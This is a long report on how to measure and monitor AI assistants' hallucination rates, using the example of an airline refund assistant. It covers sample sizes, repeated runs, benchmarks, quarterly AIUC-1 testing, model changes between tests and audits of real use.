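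Replacing every question avoids leakage but brings back sampling error from the choice of questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six commercial chatbots on current news, so its questions had to change from day to day. In such a test, a chatbot may score worse on Tuesday only because Tuesday's news was harder.

### Why 1,500 claims can be worth 400

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Twenty versions of a question about reissued tickets are not, since an assistant that misunderstands the rule will probably get most of them wrong. The same applies to several claims from one reply. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

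effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of items in each group, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

HalluHard's maximum of 1,500 claims per subject came from 100 conversations, with 15 claims from each. If *ρ*, the correlation between claims from the same conversation, were 0.2, the 1,500 claims would carry about as much information as 395 independent ones. A rate of 30% would then have a margin of about plus or minus 4.5 points, nearly double the 2.3 points that the simple formula gives.

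A tester can avoid guessing *ρ* by using the clustered bootstrap. A computer draws whole conversations at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It calculates the rate for that sample, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Because related claims stay together in every draw, the interval is wide enough to reflect their correlation.

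### Asking the same question twice

Some of the variation in answers comes from the randomness that the temperature setting allows. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable word. According to John D. Cook's *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), identical inputs can still produce different outputs in practice. Customers usually can't change the setting.

The variation can be large. In a 2025 experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of a set of scientific statements was true or false. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* reports that it gave the same answer all ten times for only 73% of the statements. The lead author, Cicek, says in SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* that some statements got five "true" and five "false" answers. ChatGPT must have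 been wrong at least once on each of the other 27%, since it gave both answers. It may also have been wrong all ten times on some of the 73%. Newer models may well be more consistent.

A tester with the budget for 2,000 replies could ask 200 questions ten times each or 2,000 questions once. The variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) has a part for each kind of noise:

variance = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *k*)

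*B* is the variance in the chance of error between questions, and *W* is the average variance of the verdicts on a single question. *n* is the number of questions, and *k* is the number of times the tester asks each one. Suppose the assistant always gets 2% of questions wrong, gets another 6% wrong half the time, and never errs on the rest. Its true rate is 5%, *B* is 0.0325 and *W* is 0.015.

| Test | Replies | Margin on either side of 5% |
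|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 200 questions, ten times each | 2,000 | 2.6 points |
| 2,000 questions, once each | 2,000 | 1.0 point |

Spending the budget on new questions improves the estimate of the overall rate far more than spending it on repeats. Repeats are worthwhile when new questions are expensive because experts must write each reference answer, or when the tester wants to know how consistently the assistant answers. They also help the tester interpret a comparison between quarters. Even if nobody changed this assistant, about 3% of its verdicts (6 questions in 200) would differ between two tests. A single answer that was right in spring and wrong in summer is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

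#### Full Fact's daily questions

For the first report on its benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The benchmark covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Full Fact's staff then graded repeated responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the responses for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

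The findings are milder than the title suggests. The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive subjects. Their recurring faults were presenting outdated information as current and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

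Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 1,540 replies, but they would still cover only 22 questions. Even if Full Fact had drawn the questions at random and a chatbot never made an error, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 13%. The daily replies are better evidence about those 22 questions, some of which affect people's rights.

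Asking only once a day also makes it hard to tell chance from real change. From one day to the next, a developer may update the model, or the chatbot's search may find a new page. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* cautions that repeating its chatbot audit weeks or months later will probably produce different outputs. Collecting several replies on the same day would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

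A chatbot can also score well on consistency while giving wrong answers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer to the same question over time", and when people word the question differently. By this definition, a chatbot that keeps quoting last year's benefit rate is more consistent than one that switches to the current rate. Full Fact avoids rewarding the outdated answer by scoring factuality and timeliness separately.

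### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions bases its main score on repetition. Kelly (2026) announced its launch on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

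*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 such prompts in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools, and used a Gemini model to grade the answers.

The main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four prompts four times, or 16 correct replies out of 16. The six runs are enough to estimate this. If *c* of the six replies to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is:

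(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

A prompt with five correct replies out of six scores 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, although the model answered it correctly 83% of the time. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so one such prompt lowers it to 33% even if the other three score 100%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single reply right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in the family right |
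|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% (±7.0) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% (±7.6) |

The best model answers 97.8% of the easy questions correctly, which is a different measure from the top score of 92.4%. If each reply had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right only about 70% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in certain prompts. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. At low effort, it solves just as many prompts at least once but much less consistently, so the extra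 reasoning improved consistency more than it added new ability. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

The margins in the last column come from a clustered bootstrap that resamples whole families. The interval for GPT-6.2 Sol, in second place with 86.9% (±5.2), overlaps Astra's. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them family by family would show more clearly whether Astra's lead is real.

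Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model in a test panel fail. It also doesn't measure hallucination specifically. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, and only 12 of the 544 prompts test whether a model recognises that something never happened or doesn't exist. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% rather than 63.0% if its refusals and the few replies that hit the length limit had counted as correct.

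People find the prompts easy but still make mistakes. Four people tried the original prompt of each family without a calculator or the web, and all four got it right in 86 of the 136 families. They weren't asked to answer each prompt 16 times, so no human score is comparable to the 92.4%.

### Reporting repeated runs

A hallucination test with repeated runs can produce three figures: the mean error, the share of questions the assistant answered wrongly at least once, and the share it answered correctly every time. Mean error is the number of false answers divided by the number of replies, and the choice of denominator matters as it does for a single run. As an example, if a tester asks two assistants 200 questions ten times each, assistant E might get 10 questions wrong every time, while assistant F gets 100 questions wrong once each and declines once to answer each of 20 others.

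| | Assistant E | Assistant F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5% | 5% |
| Questions ever answered wrongly | 5% | 50% |
| Questions always answered correctly | 95% | 40% |

The airline can read E's 10 failures and perhaps fix them by correcting a few documents. F has no short list of bad questions, but the airline could reduce its errors by generating three replies to each question and giving the customer the majority answer. If F's errors are independent, that would cut its mean error to about 1.4%. Voting would not help E, because all three replies to the questions it fails would be wrong.

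Mean error suits risks that add up over many customers, such as wrong fees that the airline later refunds. It also suits the earlier calculation of a tolerated rate, which multiplied false answers by their average cost.

The share of questions answered wrongly at least once matters more where one false answer can do serious damage, or where a customer can keep trying. Someone who wants a late refund may ask again until the assistant agrees that the limit is 90 days, and then save a screenshot. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing that answer, the chance of getting it at least once is about 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. Likewise, the share rises with the number of test runs, so a figure from ten runs can't be compared with one from three.

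For an agent that processes refunds without supervision, the airline needs the share of questions the agent answers correctly on every repetition, because abstentions and errors both keep a refund from being processed correctly. The same figure suits questions about rules that must apply equally to everyone, since two customers with identical tickets shouldn't get different deadlines.

If an assistant answers the same question correctly ten times out of ten, its chance of answering that question wrongly could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for 300 questions without an error. For the few questions where one false answer would be very costly, such as whether a non-refundable ticket can be refunded, the tester could ask each one 300 times. If all 300 replies were correct, the chance of error would be at most about 1% for that wording and that version of the assistant.

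## Quarterly testing of models that change between tests

A hallucination rate applies to the version of the assistant that was tested, and that version may soon be replaced. To deal with this, AIUC-1's requirement D002 has outside experts test for hallucinations "at least every 3 months", and AIUC sets the same interval for outside tests of harmful outputs, off-topic outputs and tool calls. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate is valid for 12 months as long as the technical tests continue at least quarterly. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so one issued in January may not show a poor result the following July.

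### The case for three months

AIUC-1 gives no reason for the three-month interval, but it makes sense for an outside test. Each test needs fresh questions, human labels to check the grader, and someone to review the flagged replies. An outside tester also needs time to agree on scope and access, and testing every day would make the tester much like an airline employee. After the test, the airline has to find the cause of each fault, fix it and confirm the fix. If outside tests were monthly, the next report could arrive before staff had dealt with the last one.

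Yearly checks suit things that change slowly, such as contracts and policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, for example, has auditors check whether reviews led to updates of a company's assurance policies in the past 12 months. A model can change several times in that period. HITRUST, a security certification body, requires monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs at least monthly, but for signs of attack, not hallucinations.

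Other rules don't specify an interval. *Statement 38*, which applies to Australian government agencies, requires them to test "periodically" after deployment and to monitor drift against metrics chosen in advance. NIST's risk framework lets each organisation decide how often to review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

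Testing at each release catches the changes a company knows about. Continuous monitoring can catch the rest, but it needs reliable reference answers to check responses against, and Rao and colleagues identify the lack of them as a barrier. The airline can avoid much of this problem by asking its assistant questions whose answers are in the refund policy.

### What can change between tests

The table compares two lists from AIUC. One comes from E004, the AIUC-1 requirement for companies to document which changes need formal approval. The other comes from AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board on which material changes should make a bank reassess a system. AIUC defines a material change as one reasonably capable of altering the risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the approved limits of use or an earlier assurance conclusion.

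| What changes | Example at the airline | Named in E004 | Named in the advice for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model replaces the one tested | Yes | Yes |
| Routing | Some questions go to a different model | No | Yes |
| Instructions | A new line tells the assistant to be brief | Yes, if material | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | An old policy page returns to the search | No | Yes |
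| Tools | The assistant loses access to a web page | No | Yes |
| Users | A storm brings thousands of unusual questions | No | Yes |
| The facts | The refund limit rises from 30 days to 60 | No | No |

E004 also covers other changes with a material effect, so a careful company could include every row. A company that copied only the named examples would leave out retrieved documents, the source of many of a refund assistant's errors. Changes in the facts are also easy to overlook, because a new refund limit can make correct answers false even if nobody changes the assistant.

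### Releases in the second half of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI together had at least nine release dates between July and late November. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the Claude launches up to October, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add the one in November. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* dates the general release of GPT-5.6 to nearly two months before GPT-6 Astra, which means July. GPT-6.2 was available by 24 November, when Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions, with scores for two GPT-6.2 models.

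| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By 24 November | GPT-6.2 |

Five of Anthropic's six launch dates fell within ten weeks, less than the three months between tests. Customers can also receive the same release on different days. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and 9to5Mac reports that enterprise customers did not have it until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI updated Codex's harness, the software around the model, at the same time, so a change in test results after the switch could come from the model, the harness or both.

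No single product uses all these models. A company that always ran the newest Claude Opus would have used five versions between 5 February and 22 September, with an average of 57 days between launches. A company can stay on an older version, which is often wise just after a test, but only until the provider retires it. On 30 September Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on 30 November, 61 days later. An assistant tested on that model in mid-September would have needed a different model before its next quarterly test.

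Some changes come without notice. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, any product that depended on the model had to use something else or stop running.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model's name can stay the same while the service around it changes. In October, Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result, but not the agent's standing instructions. Suppose the airline's assistant ran on this service, and its standing instructions told it to read the refund policy at a given address. After 7 October it would have failed to open the page and might have answered from memory instead.

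The restriction is meant to make it harder for an attacker to extract private data, and it appeared in the release notes on the day it took effect. Other changes were announced late. Customers learned from a note of 20 October that agents had been following their organisation's general web-search setting since 6 October and its list of permitted sites since 14 October. On 3 November Anthropic announced that three older models now put a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies AI-written text, in their output. There is no sign that this affected accuracy, but a test from October had measured the models without it.

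Anthropic published such notes on 24 of the 49 days from 22 September to 9 November. Most concerned billing, administration or programming tools, so somebody at the airline would have to find the few that could affect a refund answer.

Routing is harder for outside testers to track. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some topics instead. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with automatic routing in ChatGPT between quick answers and deeper reasoning. A tester who records only the product's name may therefore be averaging the results of two systems, in proportions that depend on the questions.

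#### Measured cases

The best-known study of change over time, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. An earlier draft used only primes and found a fall from 98% to 2%, because the June version tended to answer that a number wasn't prime. On a set split evenly between primes and composites, the same tendency produces a score near 50%, no better than guessing. The size of the measured change therefore depended heavily on the choice of questions.

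GPT-4 got better at some other tasks over the same three months, so the study didn't show a general decline. OpenAI had announced both versions, but a program that requested "gpt-4" without a date moved to the new version automatically.

Faults can also arise when nobody intends to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs from August and early September that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August, but after a routine change to how traffic was shared among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third could make the software drop the most probable next token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because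 Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service.

Anthropic didn't measure how these bugs affected hallucination, but a quarterly test can easily miss temporary faults like them. If a fault lasts *D* days and tests are *T* days apart, the chance that a test falls during the fault is *D*/*T*. The routing bug lasted about 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, so a quarterly test had about a 33% chance of coinciding with it. Even if a test had coincided with the bug, only two or three of 300 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%.

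#### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can check whether a model has changed without judging whether its answers are true. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected several replies to each prompt from a commercial service and compared them statistically with replies from a reference copy of the same model. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed from the reference copy's. The method requires a reference copy or a stored set of earlier replies.

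*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a model repeatedly for changes at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that the service reports for it. These vary slightly between requests, but averages over many requests can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the many services that don't report probabilities. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model alters how often each appears.

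That approach works on models that answer without reasoning first and at a low temperature setting. Customers can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set a temperature. Current products may therefore be harder to check this way than the models researchers designed the methods for. A positive result also gives no information about hallucination, since the developer may have improved the model, but it is a reason to run a proper test.

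### How long a fault can last

Suppose a fault appears at a random moment between two tests that are *T* days apart, and stays until a test detects it. The next test is *T*/2 days away on average. If each test has a probability *b* of missing the fault, the fault survives one test with probability *b*, two with probability *b*², and so on. Each survival adds *T* days, and the sum *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … equals *b*/(1 − *b*). So:

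mean delay = *T*/2 + *T* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If tests are 91 days apart and never miss a rise in the hallucination rate, the mean delay before detection is about 46 days. At 80% power (*b* = 0.2) it is about 68 days, and at 50% power about 137. For a rise from 4% to 6%, a test of 300 questions has only about 20% power, so the mean delay is about 410 days, during which a company could pass four quarterly tests. Grading the answers and correcting the fault take additional time.

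The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the fault. If no question covers the reissued tickets that the assistant now gets wrong, every test will miss the fault. The formula also assumes that the tester compares each result with a baseline from before the fault. If the airline compares each quarter only with the previous one, a fault missed in one test becomes part of the baseline for the next.

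#### How long the tested version lasts

A related calculation gives the share of time for which customers use the version that the tester examined. Suppose material changes arrive at random, on average every *τ* (tau) days. The chance that the tested version is still in use *t* days after the test is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where e is about 2.718. Averaged over the interval between tests:

share of time = (*τ*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*))

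If the model changes every six weeks on average (*τ* = 42), the tested version is in use for about 37 days, or 41% of the quarter. It has an 11% chance of lasting until the next test.

An average of six weeks between material changes is plausible for a company that always adopts the newest Claude Opus. New versions arrived every 57 days on average, and one other material change about every five months would bring the average down to six weeks. A company that keeps one version and rarely edits its documents would go much longer between changes.

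The result also depends on when the test is run. If changes came exactly every 42 days and the test date was unrelated to them, the tested version would stay in use for an average of 21 days after the test, or 23% of the quarter. Testing on the day after each quarter's first change would raise that share to about 46%. For the rest of the quarter, the old rate is untested but not necessarily wrong, because many changes leave the hallucination rate the same or lower it.

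| Days between tests | Mean delay at 80% power | Mean delay at 50% power | Share of time on the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 274 days | 548 days | 12% |
| 91 | 68 days | 137 days | 41% |
| 30 | 23 days | 45 days | 71% |
| 7 | 5 days | 11 days | 92% |

#### More tests or larger ones

The table makes frequent testing look better than it is because it holds power constant, and monthly tests need three times as many questions a year as quarterly tests with the same power. Suppose the airline is limited to 7,440 questions a year, enough for four quarterly tests with 80% power to detect a rise from 4% to 6%. Dividing them into twelve monthly tests of 620 lowers the power to about 37%, and the mean delay is still 68 days. Either size of test will almost certainly detect a large fault that raises the rate from 4% to 12%, so monthly testing cuts the mean delay for such a fault from 46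 days to 15. Small, frequent tests are therefore good for finding large faults but unreliable for small ones, which need more questions per test.

The best interval also depends on what a fault costs. Let *C* be the cost of one test, *λ* (lambda) the number of new faults per day, *h* the daily loss from a fault, and *k* the mean delay divided by *T*, which is 0.75 at 80% power. The combined daily cost of tests and undetected faults is *C*/*T* + *λhkT*, which is lowest when:

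*T* = √[*C* ÷ (*k* × *λ* × *h*)]

Suppose an outside test costs $20,000 and the airline's assistant develops two faults a year. Customers ask 20,000 major policy questions a year, and a false answer costs them $40 on average, as in the airline's plan. A fault that adds 4 percentage points to the error rate then costs about $88 a day, and the best interval between tests is about 236 days. For an airline with 100 times as many questions, it is about 24 days. By this narrow measure, which leaves out damage to reputation and every other kind of error, three months is too short for the first airline and much too long for the second, so a standard can't set a single interval that fits both.

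### How much the rest of AIUC-1 helps

One defense of D002 is that quarterly testing is a minimum and other parts of AIUC-1 cover the time between tests. C002 requires internal testing before deployment for any change that needs formal approval. E004 requires the company to decide which changes need that approval and to name a person to approve each one. E008 adds a quarterly review of these decisions, and C008 covers ongoing monitoring of outputs.

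This is a reasonable design for changes the company makes itself. If the airline replaces its model, it knows the date and can test the new version before customers see it. The evidence is weaker than that from an outside test, because the company writes the questions and grades the answers, but it comes much sooner.

E004 gives a 10% shift in performance on evaluations as an example of a material effect, but this threshold is hard to apply to hallucinations. Suppose the assistant's hallucination rate is 4%, so that 96% of its answers contain no false claim. If the threshold means 10 percentage points of accuracy, the hallucination rate could rise to almost 14% without reaching it. If it means a tenth of the hallucination rate, a rise from 4% to 4.4% would count, and a tester would need about 39,000 questions in each test to detect that with 80% power. The airline would do better to set its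 own thresholds for each cell of its plan. The threshold is also somewhat circular, because a company has to run the evaluation to find out whether a change was large enough to require one.

The defence is much weaker for changes that somebody else makes. C002 and E004 can't help if the airline doesn't know about the change. C008 could help, since regular sampling may reveal a fault whatever its cause. But AIUC treats C008 as optional, so a company can hold a certificate without meeting the one requirement designed to find problems between tests.

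Contracts could fill part of the gap. AIUC advises banks to record their providers' obligations to notify them of changes, but the examples in AIUC-1's own requirement on checking vendors (E006) cover data handling, security and compliance, not such notices. If an airline buys its assistant from a software firm that rents the model from a developer, both contracts need to require notice of changes. Even that wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's bugs in 2025, because Anthropic didn't know about them at first.

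Knowing what changed also matters because it determines how much to test. AIUC generally prefers targeted reassessment when a company can show which parts of the system a change didn't affect. A corrected phone number needs only a few questions about contacts, while a new model could affect every cell in the plan. If the airline knows only that replies have changed, it can't justify a smaller test and has to run the whole plan.

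Sigman (2026), who works for the auditor Schellman, describes in *What is AIUC-1?* a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team helps the company close gaps before running its technical tests. Customers get a better product as a result, but the first certification test measures an assistant that has just been repaired, so the result may be a poor guide to how the same assistant performs after two months of routine edits.

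### A schedule for the airline

Since small frequent tests and large occasional ones find different faults, the airline needs both, along with tests tied to changes.

| Test | When | Questions | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | Every morning | 50, drawn at random from the 900 major questions | The airline, mostly by program |
| Change test | Before each material change, or as soon as the airline learns of one | All 1,260, or the affected cells if the airline can show that the rest are unaffected | The airline's testers |
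| Outside test | Every 60 to 90 days | Fresh questions that the airline hasn't seen | An independent tester |

The daily check should go through the same chat window that customers use, and its reference answers should come from the policy in force that day. If the refund limit rises to 60 days and the assistant still answers "30 days", the check will show the error. The program should also store the model's name, the instructions and a list of the retrieved documents with each reply. When errors increase, staff can use these records to see what changed the day before.

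The outside tester could pick each test date at random, between 60 and 90 days after the previous test. This schedule satisfies D002 and requires about five tests a year instead of four. It also makes it harder for the airline to postpone a risky update until just after a test, or to make repairs just before one.

#### False alarms

At the usual 5% significance level, 365 daily tests would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the assistant never changed, and staff would soon stop investigating them. A stricter rule is to raise an alarm only when the daily test finds at least four errors in 50 answers. The table shows how this rule works if the normal error rate is 1%.

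| True error rate | Chance of an alarm on one day | Average time until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no fault) | 0.16% | 21 months |
| 2% | 1.8% | 56 days |
| 4% | 14% | 7 days |
| 8% | 57% | 2 days |

The daily check finds a severe fault almost at once but is slow to find a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%. Adding up the errors each month makes the doubling easier to detect. A month of daily checks covers about 1,500 answers, which would include about 15 errors at the normal rate and 30 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 26 errors a month would catch a full month at the doubled rate about four times in five, and would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of normal months.

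These figures assume the grader makes no mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would produce two or three false flags every morning and trigger the alarm often. The airline can limit the daily check to questions a program can grade by exact match, such as fees and deadlines, or have a refund clerk review each flag before it counts. At the earlier pace of about 18 flags an hour, this review would take roughly ten minutes a day.

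An alarm should lead to a larger test the same day, before anyone withdraws the assistant. Another 300 questions would produce about 3 errors if the rate had not changed and about 12 if it had risen to 4%. If the larger test confirms the fault and the airline has just made a change, the airline can restore the previous version while staff look for the cause. If the developer made the change, the airline may have no previous version to restore and may have to send refund questions to staff temporarily.

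#### Tuning to a known test

With 50 questions a day from a bank of 900, each question comes up about 20 times a year. Staff may end up correcting only the answers that failed, as they may when quarterly tests reuse questions. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised this danger, which they called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it.

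If the outside tester keeps its questions secret and finds a much higher error rate than the daily check finds on comparable questions, the airline's fixes have mostly improved answers to its own test questions. Replacing a tenth of the question bank each month would slow this problem, but someone has to write and check the new reference answers.

A model can become tuned to a test even if nobody reads the questions. Suppose the airline tries ten versions of its instructions on the same 300 questions and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If all ten have a true error rate of 4%, and chance affects their results independently, the chosen version's measured rate will be about 2.3% on average. The airline would record an improvement of nearly two percentage points even though that version is no better than the others. It should retest the chosen version on different questions before approving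 it under E004.

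## Comparing test results with errors in real use

A low hallucination rate on the airline's own test questions is useful only if its customers also get few false answers. Checking this requires evidence from actual use, which comes from developers who grade samples of their users' conversations, outside organisations that audit public assistants, and a few people who keep registers of cases in which false answers caused trouble.

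### Developers' samples of conversations

For the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT's everyday traffic with web search on. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, an older reasoning model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, so 100 answers contained about 34 wrong claims, but only about five answers had a major error. Most of the wrong claims were therefore probably minor.

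A later measurement of the same model gave quite different results. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety document accompanying its release) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning was wrong in 1.1% of claims and had a major error in 7.3% of answers. Compared with the earlier chart, the rate per claim had fallen by three-quarters, while the rate per answer had risen by half. An update to the model might explain some of this, but a different sample of conversations, a different way of splitting answers into claims or a different grader is more likely.

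An AI grader with web access found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims and a major error in 5.8% of its answers. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of correct claims would report a 1% error rate for a model that made no errors. A rate as low as 0.8% therefore requires a grader that very rarely rejects correct claims, and such a grader may be so lenient that it also accepts false ones.

These rates also depend on search. On the FActScore biographies, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning when browsing was disabled and 1.0% when it was enabled. A company that runs the same model without search should expect a higher error rate than the one measured in ChatGPT traffic.

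#### Conversations that users had flagged

Some of OpenAI's figures come from conversations chosen for their difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertised "a significant step up on factuality" for a small, cheap model whose reported hallucination rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7%. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". If both figures come from that test, they cover conversations in which a user had already objected to an answer. In that case, 53.6% was high partly because of how OpenAI selected the cases, and 16.7% doesn't mean that Terra misleads ordinary users one time in six.

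OpenAI similarly warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that, for the difficult safety prompts, "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". For disallowed content, OpenAI also estimates rates on a representative sample of traffic, as it did for GPT-5.5. A buyer would learn more from a hallucination rate measured on such a sample than from one measured on flagged cases.

The size of an improvement depends on the sample too. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law, but only 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. Neither percentage shows how many false claims remain. Both may also partly reflect shorter answers, since OpenAI says the new model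 fits its response to "the scale of the task". A model that makes half as many claims will make half as many false ones if its error rate per claim stays the same.

On launch day, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026). Astra's rate fell from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth, so the apparent improvement grew within hours. OpenAI continued to change the metric afterwards.

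Few ChatGPT users chat with Astra. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that since October 2026, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Luna for free users and GPT-6 Sol for most paying users, with Astra reserved for the "Pro" reasoning option. A customer who opens a free account after reading that OpenAI's best model hallucinates 2% of the time will therefore be using a different model from the one tested.

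### The broadcasters' audit

Outside auditors can test the products people use, without relying on the developer's sample or grader. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) drew on 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

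EBU (2025) announced that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. An answer can be entirely true and still count towards the 45% because it credits the wrong broadcaster, so that figure isn't a hallucination rate. The 20% figure is closer to one, but it includes outdated information, which some definitions of hallucination exclude.

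The 45% average also depends on how many answers came from each assistant. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. People don't divide their questions equally among the four, so the share of the public's answers that were faulty could have been well below 45%, or above it in a country where Gemini was popular.

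In OpenAI's chart, 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before GPT-5, contained a major error. That is close to the broadcasters' 20%, but this may be a coincidence, because OpenAI sampled ChatGPT conversations in general, while the journalists graded four assistants only on news.

Journalists are well placed to spot distortions of their own reporting, and are probably stricter about attribution than most readers. They also work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. This is a good reason to have a second group of graders check a sample, though it doesn't make the journalists' grades wrong.

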